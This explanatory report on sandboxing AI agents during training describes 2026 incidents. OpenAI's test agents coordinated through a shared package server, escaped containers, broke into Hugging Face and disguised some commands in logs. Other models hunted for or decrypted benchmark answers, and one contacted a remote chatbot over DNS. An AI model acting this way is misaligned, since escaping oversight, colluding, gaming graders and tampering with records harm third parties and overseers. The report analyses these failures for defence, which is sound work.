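Training a computer-use agent takes far more hardware per sandbox. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, describes one such agent, whose training cluster had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors. The cluster could run tens of thousands of desktops at once, with roughly one to five virtual processors per desktop. DSec had about 0.16 per sandbox at its peak, assuming each core counts as two virtual processors.

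Desktops are also harder to prepare. A programming task can start from a folder of files, while an office task may need open programs, a calendar and an inbox full of messages. *Qwen-CUA* makes long tasks easier to build and check by dividing them into phases, checking the state at the end of each and saving it as the starting point for the next.

Real websites are poor places to train agents because they require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 94 imitation web applications, built by AI agents, alongside 16 ordinary desktop programs. The training software can load any starting state into an imitation, so the same mail application can have an empty inbox in one task and a large backlog in the next. Many rollouts can share one copy of an application, each with its own private session. This takes less hardware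 than running a separate mail server for every desktop.

Each task also needs a reliable way to score the result, so Wang and colleagues use two virtual machines per task. One agent sets up the starting state on the first machine and the correctly finished state on the second. Another agent, which can't see the first agent's scripts, writes a scoring program that has to tell the two states apart. The team produced 32,112 tasks this way.

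Imitations also avoid the limits of rollback, since an email sent in an imitation mail application disappears when the software resets the session. However, a model may learn habits that work only on the imitations. Training on these tasks raised the score of the larger of two models from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, but only from 54.0% to 56.0% on WebArena, a test of browser tasks on websites that were not part of the training.

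## Whether sandboxes have held against capable models

Some of the most capable agents run in the sandboxes of the companies that train and test them, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. In 2026, some of these agents escaped their sandboxes. A sandbox can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boundary | Code exploits a flaw in the software that should confine it | Fix the flaw, or add a second boundary |
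| Faulty set-up | The software would have worked, but someone skipped an update, shared a password too widely or left a connection open | Correct the settings and keep checking them |
| Misused channel | The sandbox works as configured, and the agent uses something it permits for a purpose nobody intended | Narrow the channel or remove it |

The theft of files from Cowork through Anthropic's own API was a case of channel misuse, because the virtual machine and the proxy both worked as configured. Larger incidents tend to combine all three kinds of failure.

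### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most were running an unreleased research model, and some were running GPT-5.6 Sol. Their task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its public models from doing dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full ability, so the sandbox had to provide most of the protection.

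OpenAI's technical report describes the intended limits. Each run had its own container, many had no internet access, and agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. The server could download packages from the internet for them.

The agents also left messages for one another on the server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet themselves.

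| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team observed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to the activity, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared password and rebuilt it |
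| 8–9 July | Regained internet access | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Staff had enough information to act much earlier. Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not understand its importance. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

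At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose model it used. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The safety filters of commercial models blocked requests that contained the attacker's commands, so the company investigated with an open model on its own machines.

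OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

### What METR found

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so probably no more than about 6% of them were on the board.

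METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had found a way to produce the hidden strings within hours, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that agents were looking for solutions online, but it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer.

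Impossible tasks contributed a lot to agents' use of the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

METR's investigation concentrated on 7–13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or OpenAI's response. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents do much of the reading, though it says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

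The two accounts also seem to differ on how reliable the records are. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The statements may refer to different records, but either way, a log made outside the sandbox is better evidence than one the agent can alter.

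### Sorting the failures

| Event | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Agents used their normal access to the package server to leave messages | Misused channel |
| In May, agents with permitted web access used passwords they found online to write to Hugging Face | Misused channel |
| Many workloads shared one password for the package server | Faulty set-up |
| Agents exploited unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet | Broken boundary |
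| On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox | Broken boundary |
| On 19 July, agents took over a machine through a publicly known kernel flaw | Faulty set-up, then a broken boundary |

The package server is hard to classify because it both served the agents and formed part of the barrier between them and the internet. Even if OpenAI had fixed every flaw in it, the agents could still have used it as a message board, because that required only the access they already had. As METR understands it, the software was not designed to keep its users from communicating.

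The events of 9 July provide some evidence for using separate layers of protection. A second agent also escaped its container and took over its host virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it when it tried to reach the internet from there. It got past them only by exploiting the shared package server.

Another sandbox in the same incident did hold. The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for attacks on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation were not compromised, and the isolation protected its other customers. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the customer's application had no login and the agents could run code there and use its network connection without breaking Modal's boundary.

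### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had reported that its Claude models sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The models had also searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test and, in another case, recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The history search was a case of a misused channel, because the answers were in files the model could open. Anthropic's brief description of the escapes doesn't show which kind of failure they were.

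More cases became public over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically and independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious.

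Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Claude seems mostly to have misused access that the evaluations had allowed.

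OpenAI had another incident after it tightened its sandboxes. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September because an agent had used DNS lookups to contact a remote chatbot. This was probably another misused channel.

These reports don't show how often sandboxes fail, because companies choose what to publish and rarely say how many runs had no incident. Benchmarks can measure models' ability to escape more systematically, but not how often they escape in practice. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which capable models have found and exploited known types of weakness planted in containers.

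### Whether sandboxing is enough

Anthropic's experience suggests that established isolation software is reliable. In May 2026, the company wrote that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software in its products had been "dependable", but that its own proxy had failed. It concluded that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself.

The OpenAI incident supports only part of Anthropic's statement. The package server was a commercial product that many companies use, so buying established software did not provide protection. A better rule might be to distrust any software whose designers did not expect its own users to attack it. gVisor's designers expected such attacks, but a package server normally serves trusted programmers. Anthropic's statement is also about products for the public, whose users rarely give an agent an impossible hacking task and let it work for days.

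In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The model found three ways out, the last after Dinaburg had updated the software. Dinaburg concludes that developers should treat such an agent like a skilled and persistent human attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees that an ordinary virtual machine won't contain such an agent and quotes Dinaburg's explanation that there is "simply too much attack surface", as even a display gives the agent more code to attack.

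This is strong evidence about agents' ability to escape, but it doesn't show how often they would try without being told to. The test also covered only one type of virtual machine, QEMU, on one developer's computer. It did not include a microVM, which should be harder to escape because its software is much smaller.

The OpenAI incident adds little evidence against virtual machines. On 9 July the agents broke out of containers into the virtual machine around them, and on 19 July they broke out of another container. OpenAI responded by requiring a microVM for every workload in that research environment. This requirement makes sense even if Dinaburg is right, because a boundary that takes a capable agent many hours to break gives a monitoring system time to detect the attempt.

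Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve. Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If personal agents exchanged messages through email or shared documents, they would create the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. Green adds that OpenAI researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves, but has not seen one outside the laboratory.

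OpenAI's records support the concern that agents influence one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this did not protect Hugging Face because hundreds of others continued.

Sandboxing also can't control what an agent does with a service it needs. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

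The evidence fits a position between Anthropic's and Dinaburg's. An ordinary container or virtual machine is still reasonable protection for someone who wants an agent to run `chart.py`. That agent has little reason to attack its sandbox, and the more likely dangers are mistakes and malicious spreadsheets. One boundary is not enough for an agent with advanced hacking skills, few safeguards and a task it cannot complete. In that case, the services its sandbox shares with others need as much protection as the sandbox itself.

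### What the responses cost in useful work

By the end of August, OpenAI had removed the package server from the affected environment, restricted outgoing connections and begun adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and also covers faster patching, separate machines, continual testing and a rapid halt.

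Cutting off the internet removes the most direct route to other people's systems, but it also stops models from practising on the live web. Copies of websites can replace some of that practice. In August, OpenAI still planned to provide saved pages for high-risk tasks that needed them and to consider live access for other research case by case. Cutting off access can also cause trouble if some tasks still depend on it. In May, one agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on Google Drive links it could not open. It kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the package server. Anyone who removes internet access should therefore also remove the tasks that need it.

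Faster patching would have removed the kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package server earlier that month without fixing this flaw, which had been public for weeks. But patching can't remove flaws that nobody has discovered. OpenAI blocked one route through the package server on 5–6 July, and agents found a different one within days. Updating a kernel also usually means restarting the machine, which interrupts whatever is running, and the update can break research software. Being able to pause and resume sandboxes would reduce the disruption from restarts.

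Separate machines limit how far an escaped agent can go, but stronger isolation takes more hardware. Based on DeepSeek's figures for one machine, a company that moved from containers to microVMs might need up to four times as many machines. Without shared services, each environment also needs all its software in advance.

In continual testing, capable models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses before other models do. This can catch a faulty set-up soon after someone introduces it, which matters because research systems change every day. The tests use computing power, can crash machines and must themselves run in secure sandboxes. If no attack succeeds, they show only that the testing model failed to get out, and a later model may find a weakness it missed. Outside researchers could help, but they need to know how the sandbox works. A Harvard researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's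 *When AI goes rogue* (2026) understands why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description, but argues that sandboxes would be safer if more people looked for problems.

OpenAI also uses other models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring. In another test after the incident, the instructions and harness from its public products cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same factor applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain, and one agent can be enough to find a flaw and share it. A test of a model's full hacking ability may also have to omit some of these safeguards.

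Stopping a model quickly limits the damage once someone notices a problem. In a November post, OpenAI said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. In June, however, the delay occurred because people saw the activity and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's newer rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will stop some harmless runs, and interrupting a training run can leave many expensive processors idle. Stopping the model doesn't stop programs it has left running on someone else's machines.

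OpenAI has not disclosed the total cost, but it describes substantial engineering work and "significant cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI also plans to reduce the agents' incentive to escape by rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, it could prevent some attacks at a much lower hardware cost. But OpenAI trained the research model to persist because difficult work requires it, and a model that stops too readily will give up on some tasks it could have solved.
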